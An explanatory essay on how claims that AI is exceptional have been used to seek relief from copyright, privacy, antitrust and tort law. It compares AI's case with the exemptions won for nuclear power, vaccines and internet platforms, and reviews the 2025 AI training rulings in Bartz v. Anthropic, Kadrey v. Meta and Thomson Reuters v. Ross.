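# How arguments about AI's transformative power have been used to seek exemptions from existing law

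## What does it mean to seek an exemption because AI is special?

In March 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the White House that applying the fair use doctrine to AI was "a matter of national security" (OpenAI, 2025). This US doctrine permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, and OpenAI wanted the government to defend it as a legal basis for training AI models on such works.

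Requests for such exemptions rest on AI exceptionalism, the claim that AI differs so much from other technologies that ordinary legal rules should not apply to it unchanged. AI companies, investors, officials and some safety advocates have made this claim about copyright, privacy, competition and liability law, and about the power of US states to pass their own AI laws. A company can use it to seek lighter rules, arguing that AI is too valuable to hold back, but a safety advocate can also use it to seek stricter rules because of AI's dangers.

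In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) define exceptionalism as treating AI as novel enough to warrant "exceptional forms of governance, liability waivers, and deferred accountability", which covers both special rules and exemptions. They say people "routinely" invoke it to weaken ordinary legal duties. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got into datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and discussion turned to unpredictable machines instead of the company's security failures. This is an example of deflecting blame, which is less formal than asking a legislature or a court for relief, and one incident doesn't show that the practice is routine.

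*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) compares weaker and stronger views of how different a technology must be before the law should change. On a very weak view, a technology is exceptional as soon as legislators see a need for new laws about it, and robots already met that standard when Calo wrote. On a strong view, held by some early internet scholars, the internet was a separate sovereign that no existing legal system could govern. Calo took a middle position, that a technology is exceptional when it requires "a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to reproduce, or if necessary displace, an existing balance of values. Even if AI is exceptional in this sense, that is a reason to revise a rule so that it still serves its purpose, but not by itself a reason to exempt AI from it.

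### The forms relief takes

An exemption, in the broad sense, is any relief from a rule that would otherwise apply. It need not carry the name.

- A new statutory exception: the legislature changes the statute so that it no longer reaches the conduct. Several countries have text-and-data-mining exceptions, which permit copying works for computational analysis.
- A favorable reading of an old doctrine: a court holds that training a model is fair use, and no statute changes.
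- A safe harbor or an immunity: a safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, while a full immunity protects it whether or not it took care.
- A temporary waiver: a regulator lifts a requirement for a limited period. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes "regulatory sandboxes" this way, and notes that they often come with substitute requirements.
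- Non-enforcement: the rule stays on the books and nobody applies it. The privacy scholars Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, argue that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, has escaped a reckoning with privacy law largely because scrapers act as if anything public were free to take.
- Preemption: federal law displaces state law.

A single document can include several of these. In its submission, OpenAI also sought preemption of some state laws and liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary federal program, and it suggested a national security waiver from environmental review.

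The form an exemption takes affects how easily anyone can contest it. Legislators have to vote for a statutory exception, and a court has to give reasons for a favorable reading of the law. If a law goes unenforced, there may be no decision to appeal.

### Asking a court and asking a legislature

OpenAI told the White House that AI training already "aligns with the core objectives of copyright and the fair use doctrine". This is a claim about existing law that a court can test, not a request to be excused from it. A company that asks a legislature for an exception is arguing that the law should allow its conduct, and it needs the exception only if the law forbids that conduct now, or might.

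Some arguments for an exemption can be made to a legislature but not to a court. The clearest authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics barred members from submitting competitive bids. When the government sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, the society answered that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The trial court made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not have to, because the question under the Act is whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Court wrote that the argument that an industry has special characteristics "is properly addressed to Congress", where it may justify an exemption. According to the society's website, the Court reaffirmed the point in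 2021, when it struck down limits on education-related compensation for college athletes.

Copyright judges have more discretion than antitrust judges. The statute requires them to consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The list is not closed, so a judge can also consider wider public benefits, though none of the four listed factors concerns China.

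A legislature can weigh whatever it likes, and it can attach conditions to an exception, such as payments to authors or an expiry date. But asking for a new exception is tactically risky for a company, because opponents can then argue that even the company doubts existing doctrine covers what it does. This may be why OpenAI spoke of "preserving" the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted material.

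### Five arguments for relief

The race argument is that a legal burden on domestic AI companies will let China or another rival take the lead. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies have no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The necessity argument is that nobody can build AI, or build it well, while obeying the rule. For example, a developer might say that nobody could train a useful language model using only books old enough to be out of copyright.

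The novelty argument is that legislators wrote a rule for other things and it does not fit AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made this argument in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), observing that most federal rules predate modern AI and often assume a human operator.

The safety argument is that relief from a rule would make AI safer. For example, rival laboratories might seek an antitrust waiver so that they could jointly delay a dangerous model. The waiver would permit agreements between competitors that competition law might otherwise forbid.

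Those who make the public-benefit argument accept that an exemption would harm some people but claim that the gain would be larger. A health company might argue that it should be allowed to train on patient records without consent because earlier diagnoses would be worth more than the lost privacy.

These arguments need different evidence. The necessity argument is a claim about engineering, and one good model whose developer obeyed the rule would disprove it. The race argument requires evidence, at least, that the rule slows domestic companies and that the rival gains as a result. The public-benefit argument can be entirely true without explaining why the people who bear the loss should not be compensated.

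### What the four bodies of law protect

Copyright lets authors control, for a limited term, who may copy, adapt and distribute their works, so they can charge for permission or refuse it. It does not protect facts or ideas, which is why developers stress that their models extract patterns from text. An exemption for training deprives writers, artists and publishers of license fees and the power to refuse.

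Data protection law gives people some control over information about themselves, even when somebody else holds it. Organizations must typically say what they collect, use it only for the stated purpose, take no more than they need, and respect people's rights to see or delete their data. As Solove and Hartzog show, scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all of these principles, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation largely protects personal data even after it has become public. An exemption would hurt people with personal information online, many of whom have never dealt with the company collecting it.

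Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, prohibits rivals from fixing prices or dividing up markets and dominant firms from shutting others out. The Supreme Court has said that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition brings lower prices and better goods. An exemption harms customers and smaller firms trying to enter the market.

Tort law makes a person or company that wrongfully injures someone pay compensation. Most claims over accidents are for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful, but if a company is immune, the injured person has to bear the costs of the injury.

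One web page can fall under two of these regimes at once. A blogger's post about their own illness is both a copyrighted work and personal data, so a ruling that copying it was fair use would not settle whether the copying broke privacy law. Solow-Niederman (2026) argues in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* that the boundary between copyright and privacy law is blurring in practice, although their formal requirements differ, and that companies exploit the blurring to get data.

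### Three questions to put to a request

1. Did the court, regulator or legislature grant the relief?
2. Is the factual premise true?
3. Would the premise, if true, support relief of that kind and breadth?

In an invented case, a start-up sells software that reads chest scans. It asks a state legislature for permanent immunity from lawsuits over "artificial intelligence in health care", because no insurer will cover it and because the software catches cancers that doctors miss. The legislature grants only two years of immunity, and only for pilot projects in six hospitals.

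Suppose two insurers would cover the software, though at a high price, and a clinical trial confirms that it finds more cancers. The premise about insurance would then be false as stated, and the medical premise would be true.

On the third question, even if both were true, a missing insurance market would be a decent reason for the state to set up a compensation fund, or perhaps to cap damages, but a poor reason to leave a misdiagnosed patient with nothing. It would be no reason to protect the makers of hospital billing software, which the phrase "artificial intelligence in health care" would also cover.

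A legislature may grant an exemption on a false premise or turn down a sound request. Broad requests deserve particular suspicion, because a request to exempt "AI" usually has evidence for only some of what the exemption would cover. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that "AI" can refer to computational methods, single models, applications, infrastructure or speculative future systems, and that a claim about one of these need not hold for another.

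### The case against exceptionalism, and the rules that misfire

The best-known objection comes from privacy law. Solove's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) uses "AI exceptionalism" to name the mistake of treating AI as so special that we fail to see its privacy problems as existing ones, "just enhanced". Privacy law has tried for decades to govern the gathering and processing of personal data, which AI systems also do. A separate regime that begins only when a company crosses "some magical line" into AI, "as if it were a parallel universe", would divide practices that belong together. Solove also compares adding AI rules to weak privacy law with adding a story to a building on a bad foundation.

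Solove mostly worries that special AI statutes would distract from fixing privacy law, which he thinks is "not up to the task". But his reasoning works at least as well against exemptions for AI. If a company's collection of medical details was a problem before it trained models, it is still a problem afterwards. He sometimes relies on the view that AI is rebranded machine learning and not radically new. That is the weaker part of his case, and the objection to exemptions doesn't need it, because a wholly new machine could still expose the same person's medical history.

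People with very different politics broadly agree that general law should apply to AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) wants fewer technology statutes and trusts the general law of tort, contract and fraud to cope with AI as it did with earlier inventions. He mainly objects to special burdens on technology, but he values general law because it applies to everyone, "politically favored or not", and that reason also counts against favoring one industry. The Cato Institute quotes Rohit Chopra, who was director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2023: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Cato uses the quote to answer critics of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, since the proposals would leave general laws on fraud or discrimination in force. A person can therefore reject AI exceptionalism and still support preemption of AI-only statutes, but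 it is much harder to reconcile that rejection with support for an AI-only immunity from negligence suits.

The reply is that some existing rules do fit AI poorly. Regulators designed vehicle safety standards around a human driver and medical device rules around discrete updates, but an AI diagnostic tool may update continuously. OSTP distinguishes two kinds of problem. In a "regulatory mismatch", officials can still achieve the rule's goal by applying it flexibly, through waivers, exemptions or pilot programs. In a "structural incompatibility", the law requires something like a human decision-maker, and legislators may have to rewrite it if officials have no flexibility. OSTP's notice requested examples and gave few, so it is weak evidence of how common these problems are. OSTP also ruled out "complete de-regulation" as a way to get AI's benefits. Solove would probably accept much of this.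 He thinks Judge Frank Easterbrook was only "partially right" to say in the 1990s that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did, and he grants that AI raises issues that need special consideration.

An existing rule that fits a new technology poorly can also hurt people other than the company. In tort, an injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. Calo expected robots to behave in ways that would surprise everyone involved, including their makers, which could leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible. He suggested relying less on foreseeability and, in criminal law, creating a new misdemeanor for deploying a machine that is physically capable of a specific harm and then causes it. Both changes would make the law stricter for whoever deploys the machine.

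## Have earlier technologies won exemptions with similar arguments?

Congress gave legal relief to new industries several times before AI companies began asking for it. It capped the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, moved most claims against vaccine makers into a compensation program in 1986, and protected internet companies from many claims over their users' posts in 1996 and 1998. Supporters of these laws used versions of the necessity and novelty arguments, but the terms for people who stood to lose from the relief differed greatly from law to law.

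### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. Two years later, Time reported, companies had committed more than $150 million to five plants but had not started building any, mainly because they lacked liability insurance. Francis McCune, a vice president of the reactor builder General Electric, told Congress that liability was the "gravest problem now facing the atomic energy business".

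Insurers were wary of covering nuclear reactors because a single accident could ruin them, they had no accident record from which to set a price, and there were few reactors across which to spread the risk. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, reports that insurers could offer $60 million of cover by pooling their capacity. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that this was not enough. Chief Justice Burger later described their position as a "categorical unwillingness to participate" without a limit on liability.

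In 1956 the Senate passed an alternative, a bill for the government to build reactors itself, but the House rejected it. The bill's supporters had warned that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. These senators were therefore already using the race argument in the 1950s, but to support public construction.

Congress instead passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of damages from a nuclear accident and the government the next $500 million. The act capped liability at that total of $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 money.

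The government's share has since almost disappeared for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system now works:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this comes to $15 billion.
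3. A surcharge of 5% can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that the industry owes nothing. Congress decides whether to pay victims more, and the Act names no source for the money.

Reactor owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident, and they pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

In return, since 1966, victims of a severe release of radiation have had to prove only their injury, the size of their loss and that the radiation caused it. They do not have to prove fault or identify the contractor that made the mistake, because the scheme covers everyone who might be liable. However, ordinary US property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, so homeowners cannot claim on their own policies.

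The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That was well within the first layer of coverage, and no US accident has reached the second.

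A worse accident could exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $200 billion. They also collected US plant owners' estimates of off-site costs in the most extreme accidents, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion.

### Is the cap a subsidy, and was it necessary?

The cap on nuclear plant owners' liability is a subsidy. The economist Anthony Heyes points out in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2002) that a company saves money every year that it does not have to insure its full liability, whether or not an accident happens. The industry replies that plant owners pay for their own coverage, but they pay only for coverage up to the cap.

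The size of the subsidy is much less clear. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) extrapolated from the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage and estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, falling to $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Heyes and a co-author later corrected an error, which cut the estimates roughly tenfold. But Heyes calls both sets of estimates unreliable because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster, which nobody does.

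The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* based its estimate on engineering studies of accident risk instead. The estimate was about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The published calculation doesn't fully explain this figure. It describes an accident that causes $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. Either other accidents make up most of the total or one of the figures is wrong.

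Even if the subsidy is this small, utilities might not build without it, because their directors may refuse a remote chance of bankruptcy even when its average annual cost is trivial, and in the 1950s insurers had no more coverage to sell them. But the evidence that the cap was necessary came largely from the testimony of companies that wanted it. Heyes also objects that the fact that nobody would do something without a subsidy is no reason to subsidize it, which I think is the best argument made against the Act. Supporters also have to show that the activity is worth having and that the market undervalues it.

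The cap survived a constitutional challenge. In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two planned Duke Power plants sued to strike it down. To get into court, they had to show that the plants probably would not exist without the Act, which meant relying on the industry's own argument that the cap was necessary. They won at trial but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). The justices held that a guaranteed fund, payment without proof of fault and Congress's promise to act if damages exceeded the cap were a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits.

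The Court compared the fund with what victims could collect from a bankrupt utility, not with their full losses. Trout (2024) makes the same comparison in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which proposes a version of the nuclear scheme for AI developers. This comparison is a fair defense of a cap set well above what a company could pay and combined with compulsory insurance, but it would not justify a cap alone.

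### Section 230

Internet companies had a more specific problem, because two court rulings made it safest for them not to moderate at all. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it carried without knowing the contents. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy was a publisher, and so could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy screened its message boards.

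Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 to remove this penalty. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, and separately protects good-faith decisions to take material down. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Lawyers disagree about whether the protection for other people's words covers what a chatbot writes.

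The novelty argument was sound here. Defamation law was based on the assumption that publishers read what they print, but Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day. The relief still went further than this problem required. Shortly after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts celebrating the attack, with the phone number of a Seattle man, Kenneth Zeran. He received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after it knew about the posts. Zeran could still sue the person who wrote them, but he never found out who it was.

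Congress asked for very little in exchange. A 1998 amendment requires services to tell new customers that parental controls are available.

### The copyright safe harbors

Copyright liability had to be addressed separately because Section 230 excludes it and because a person can infringe copyright without knowing it. In 1993 a federal court in Florida held the operator of a small bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that his subscribers had uploaded, although he said he had been unaware of them. Online services wanted protection from such claims, but in 1995 a Clinton administration working group considered that premature, reasoning that the services were better placed than copyright owners to police their customers.

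The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was a compromise. It created safe harbors for four activities: transmitting data, caching it, hosting users' material and linking to it. A company that hosts material has to meet several conditions:

- register an agent to receive complaints;
- promptly remove material after a valid notice, or once it otherwise learns of the infringement;
- adopt and carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers;
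- take no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

The host does not have to search for infringements. A user who thinks a complaint is wrong can object, and the host then restores the material unless the copyright owner sues.

A company can lose this protection if it doesn't enforce its own policy against repeat infringers, and in 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that Cox, an internet provider, had done so. Copyright owners still complain that they have to find every infringing copy themselves, and in 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance between copyright owners and online services had shifted against the owners.

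### Did cyberspace need its own law?

Section 230 became law on February 8, 1996. That same day John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He was angry about another part of the same legislation, which restricted indecent material online. "You have no sovereignty where we gather", he told governments, and he argued that legal ideas of property and identity were based on matter and that cyberspace contained no matter.

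In *Law and Borders* (1996), David Johnson and David Post made a legal case for treating cyberspace as a separate place where operators and users would make most of the law. They wrote that territorial law makes sense because a state has power within its borders, acts mostly have their effects nearby, residents have a say in the rules, and travelers know from a border that the rules are about to change. They thought the internet undermined all four of these reasons.

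Judge Easterbrook thought internet law should not be a separate subject, and compared it to "the law of the horse." Courts have decided many cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but he argued that a course on those cases would teach students less than courses on contract and tort. *Unsettled Law* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) recounts that he expected many predictions about technology to fail, and wanted lawmakers to clarify existing law and then apply it online.

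Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that lawyers could learn something general about regulation from cyberspace. He argued that law is only one of four things that constrain people, along with social norms, prices and architecture, which online means code. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not. Programmers could change the code to identify children, and governments could require them to do so. Code could also override compromises in the law, for example by blocking copying that fair use permits.

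Barlow, Johnson and Post were wrong that governments could not enforce territorial law online. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo objected that it could not tell where its users were, but experts told the court that it could identify about 70% of those in France by their internet addresses. The case also supports Lessig, because a change in the code made the territorial law enforceable. Johnson and Post were more accurate in predicting that operators would write many of the everyday rules, although users have had little say in them.

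Easterbrook was right about much of private law, and one of his own rulings helped make him right. In a 1996 case about boxed software, he held that buyers could be bound by terms they saw only after paying, and courts later built on this for online agreements. But Congress did write special internet laws. Atkinson and Morrison list four laws as evidence against him, though two of them, on hacking and electronic surveillance, date from 1986, before the dispute began. The other two, a copyright act and a children's privacy law, both from 1998, are valid counterexamples, as is Section 230. Lessig's later position was fairly modest. He would keep settled doctrine as the default and make exceptions "when technology has changed fundamentally" and the consequences for important institutions are severe.

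### Vaccine injuries

Vaccine makers had better evidence than reactor builders that they needed an exemption, because some had already left the market. By the mid-1980s, parents were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the vaccine's three makers had withdrawn, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

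The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends claimants first to a federal compensation program, where the government is the defendant. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. Claimants do not have to prove fault, and the program presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after vaccination. The Act caps awards for pain and suffering at $250,000, a limit Congress had not raised by 2025. It also requires manufacturers and doctors to report certain adverse events.

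Claimants who reject the program's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Act bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs.

### Payment, duties and withdrawal

The nuclear and vaccine schemes both provide a limited fund to pay injured people. The copyright safe harbors at least let owners get infringing copies removed. Section 230 left Zeran with neither money nor a right to removal.

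The two internet laws are also worth comparing because they applied to the same companies at the same time. YouTube grew into the world's largest video site while answering copyright notices, so a duty to remove material after a complaint did not prevent growth. The same duty might not have worked for defamation, because a host can rarely tell whether an accusation is true, whereas it can often recognize a pirated film. The court in Zeran's case feared that companies would delete whatever anyone complained about.

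None of these industries lost its relief when it matured. Congress expected Price-Anderson to last ten years but has repeatedly extended the authority to cover new reactors. The most recent extension, in 2024, added 40 years, although Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended ten in a 2021 draft of the NRC's report to Congress. Section 230 had no expiry date. Congress removed some of its protection in 2018, for claims connected with sex trafficking. In 2025, it separately required platforms to respond to valid requests within 48 hours by taking down intimate images posted without consent.

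The public's share of the nuclear risk did shrink. In 1975 Congress required each large reactor's owner to promise up to $5 million toward any accident, and provided that the government's obligation would fall as the pool of these promises grew. When the NRC licensed the 80th such reactor in November 1982, the pool and private insurance together reached $560 million. The government's obligation for large reactors effectively ended then without another vote, while the industry kept its cap on liability.

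## Did American courts and officials accept that AI training needs relief from copyright?

Congress helped reactor builders and vaccine makers by passing statutes. AI companies in the United States have mostly avoided asking Congress for a copyright exception. Instead, they have asked judges to hold that fair use already covers training and asked the White House to support them.

AI developers need a defense against copyright claims because training involves copying at several stages. A developer downloads or scans millions of works, stores and cleans them, and then feeds the text to a model. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Copyright owners can object to these copies even if the finished model never reproduces a sentence of their work. The text a model writes for users raises separate legal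 questions, so a company can win on training and still lose on outputs.

### How the four factors apply to training

Judges weigh the factors together, though the first and fourth usually matter most.

1. Purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", which means that it has a different purpose or character from the original. Developers say that novelists write books for people to read, whereas they copy the books to teach a machine how language works. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed this idea in a case about a portrait of the musician Prince, which Andy Warhol had based on a photograph. Both pictures could illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the Court held that new expression alone did not justify that use.
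2. Nature of the work. Novels and songs get more protection than factual works. Training sets contain both.
3. Amount copied. Developers copy whole works. Courts have sometimes allowed this when the purpose required it and the public saw little of the copy.
4. Effect on the market. A model might reproduce passages, so that readers no longer need the book. Authors might lose fees for licensing their work as training data. Or people might use the model to flood the market with competing works that infringe nobody's copyright, which lawyers call market dilution. Judges disagree about whether lost training fees and dilution count.

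### What investors and companies asked for

In 2023, before any court had ruled on AI training, the US Copyright Office invited comments on AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz replied that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that copyright law permits copying to extract statistical facts. It warned that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models, and that upsetting investors' expectations would harm American competitiveness and national security.

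The amount already invested in AI is a weak argument to make to a court. None of the four fair use factors concerns how much the copier has spent, and if spending counted, a company could gain a right to copy by investing quickly enough. The investment is also weak evidence that AI needs relief from copyright. Reactor builders in the 1950s held back their money until Congress acted, but AI investors spent theirs while the legal question was still open, so the uncertainty did not stop them. They can reply that they would have invested less if they had expected to lose.

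In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called its copyright proposals "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". Lehane (2025), the OpenAI vice president who signed the submission, asked the government to resist the spread of stricter foreign copyright rules, check whether other countries were restricting American companies' access to data, release more government data, and monitor lawsuits, intervening "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". He described fair use as long established and predictable, but also listed the United States among the countries that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". Both statements could be true, but in making the second he conceded that a court might rule against OpenAI.

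Google told the White House in the same month that fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions let developers avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. This argument is more modest than saying that AI cannot exist without free copying. It also fits the doctrine better, because some scholars have long seen fair use as a remedy for cases in which bargaining would cost more than the use is worth. But a company's wish to avoid negotiating is a weak reason on its own, and Google's argument gets weaker as more publishers sign licensing deals.

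### The scholars who got there first

The developers' best argument predates their requests. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009) that copying should not normally infringe if the author's expression never reaches a human audience. He calls this nonexpressive use. For example, a search engine copies web pages to index them, and a plagiarism checker copies student essays to compare them. Copyright does not protect facts, and a machine that measures how often one word follows another is collecting facts about the text.

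Courts had already reached results that fit this theory. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that a plagiarism checker's copying of student essays was fair use. In 2015 another held the same about Google Books, for which Google scanned more than 20 million books so that people could search them and read short snippets. AI companies can therefore say that they are relying on an existing principle that also covers older machines, rather than asking for an exemption because AI is special.

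A weakness of the comparison with Google Books is that a search result might lead someone to buy the book, whereas a language model can write something to read instead. Sag has also acknowledged that models sometimes memorize and reproduce works. He calls one version of this the Snoopy problem. A model that has processed thousands of pictures of the cartoon dog can draw Snoopy on request, and it is hard to call that nonexpressive.

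### Three rulings from 2025

In 2025, three federal trial judges ruled on AI training. The table shows which side each factor favored. For *Bartz*, it covers only the copies Anthropic used for training.

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | ROSS |
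| Amount | Anthropic | Meta | ROSS |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use on this record | Not fair use |

### Anthropic and the pirated library

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online libraries. It also bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a permanent library and chose books from it for training. Three authors sued the company in 2024.

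In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each kind of copying. He held that the training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative." The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, which made this part of the case much easier for Anthropic. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones for its own use. But keeping the pirated library was not fair. Anthropic had kept books it had decided not to train on, and Alsup did not accept that a later lawful use would excuse the piracy.

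The authors also complained that Claude would help people write an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result.

After ruling against Anthropic over its pirated library, Alsup allowed the case to proceed as a class action for the owners of about 480,000 works. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when infringement is willful, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no license for future training. Because the case settled, no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training.

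In the same week, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion. It could evidently afford a large copyright bill, and it had already shown it could buy books. But the $1.5 billion covered fewer than half a million works, and licenses for everything in a training set might cost much more.

### Meta won, but the judge warned the industry

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same California court decided a suit against Meta by 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative, and he ruled for Meta. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

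The plaintiffs made two arguments about harm to their market. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but in tests it produced no more than 50 words of any of them, even when experts tried to make it produce more. They also said they had lost licensing fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an author can lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one, which was the question in the case.

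He thought market dilution was a better argument. Somebody could use a model to produce huge numbers of romance novels, and human romance writers might then sell fewer books, even if none of the new novels copied theirs. He expected dilution to win many cases for copyright owners, but the plaintiffs in this one had barely mentioned it.

Many copyright scholars object to the dilution theory. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article that defends training as transformative, calls dilution "new" and "untested". A romance novelist has never had a right to stop other people from writing romance novels. Causation is also a problem, because a model would still write romances if its developer removed any one author's books from the training data.

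Defenders of the dilution theory can point to the statute, under which courts consider how the use affects the market for the work, whether or not the competing product infringes. The Supreme Court has also told judges to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, which partly answers the causation problem. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor because no child can produce thousands of books. He seems right, but that leaves open whether copyright law should be the remedy for competition on that scale. An author relying on dilution will still need evidence of lost sales.

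Chhabria was harshest about the necessity argument. Meta had told him that a ruling against the company would badly serve the public interest, and he called it "ridiculous" to suggest that copyright rulings against developers would stop the technology. Developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from these products, he reasoned, and would find a way to pay for books if they were as necessary as the developers said. This reply works against large companies, because the more valuable they say AI will be, the harder it is for them to argue that they can't afford licenses. It is less convincing for a university laboratory or a small start-up, which may need the same books but have no such revenue.

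### ROSS and the 2,243 headnotes

The third case began before ChatGPT existed. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database of court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. ROSS shut down its product in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

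The appeals court's opinion explains how ROSS used the headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes these steps:

1. ROSS hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos.
2. Each memo contained a legal question, and the writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.
3. They added four to six passages from court opinions and labeled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant as an answer. The "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
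4. ROSS converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its search engine to recognize which passages answer which questions.

Users never saw a headnote. They typed a question and got passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, at first left fair use for a jury. In 2023 he thought the copying would be transformative if the AI only studied language patterns in the headnotes, according to JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn't Say About Fair Use*. He changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and found that 2,243 of the questions were so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the judicial opinions, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

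Bibas also disagreed with the California judges about licensing. He thought there was an "obvious" potential market for training data, as the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and welcomed the ruling, points out in *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. ROSS also argued that its product benefited the public by giving people better access to the law. Bibas replied that the public could already read the opinions and had no right to Thomson Reuters's analysis of them.

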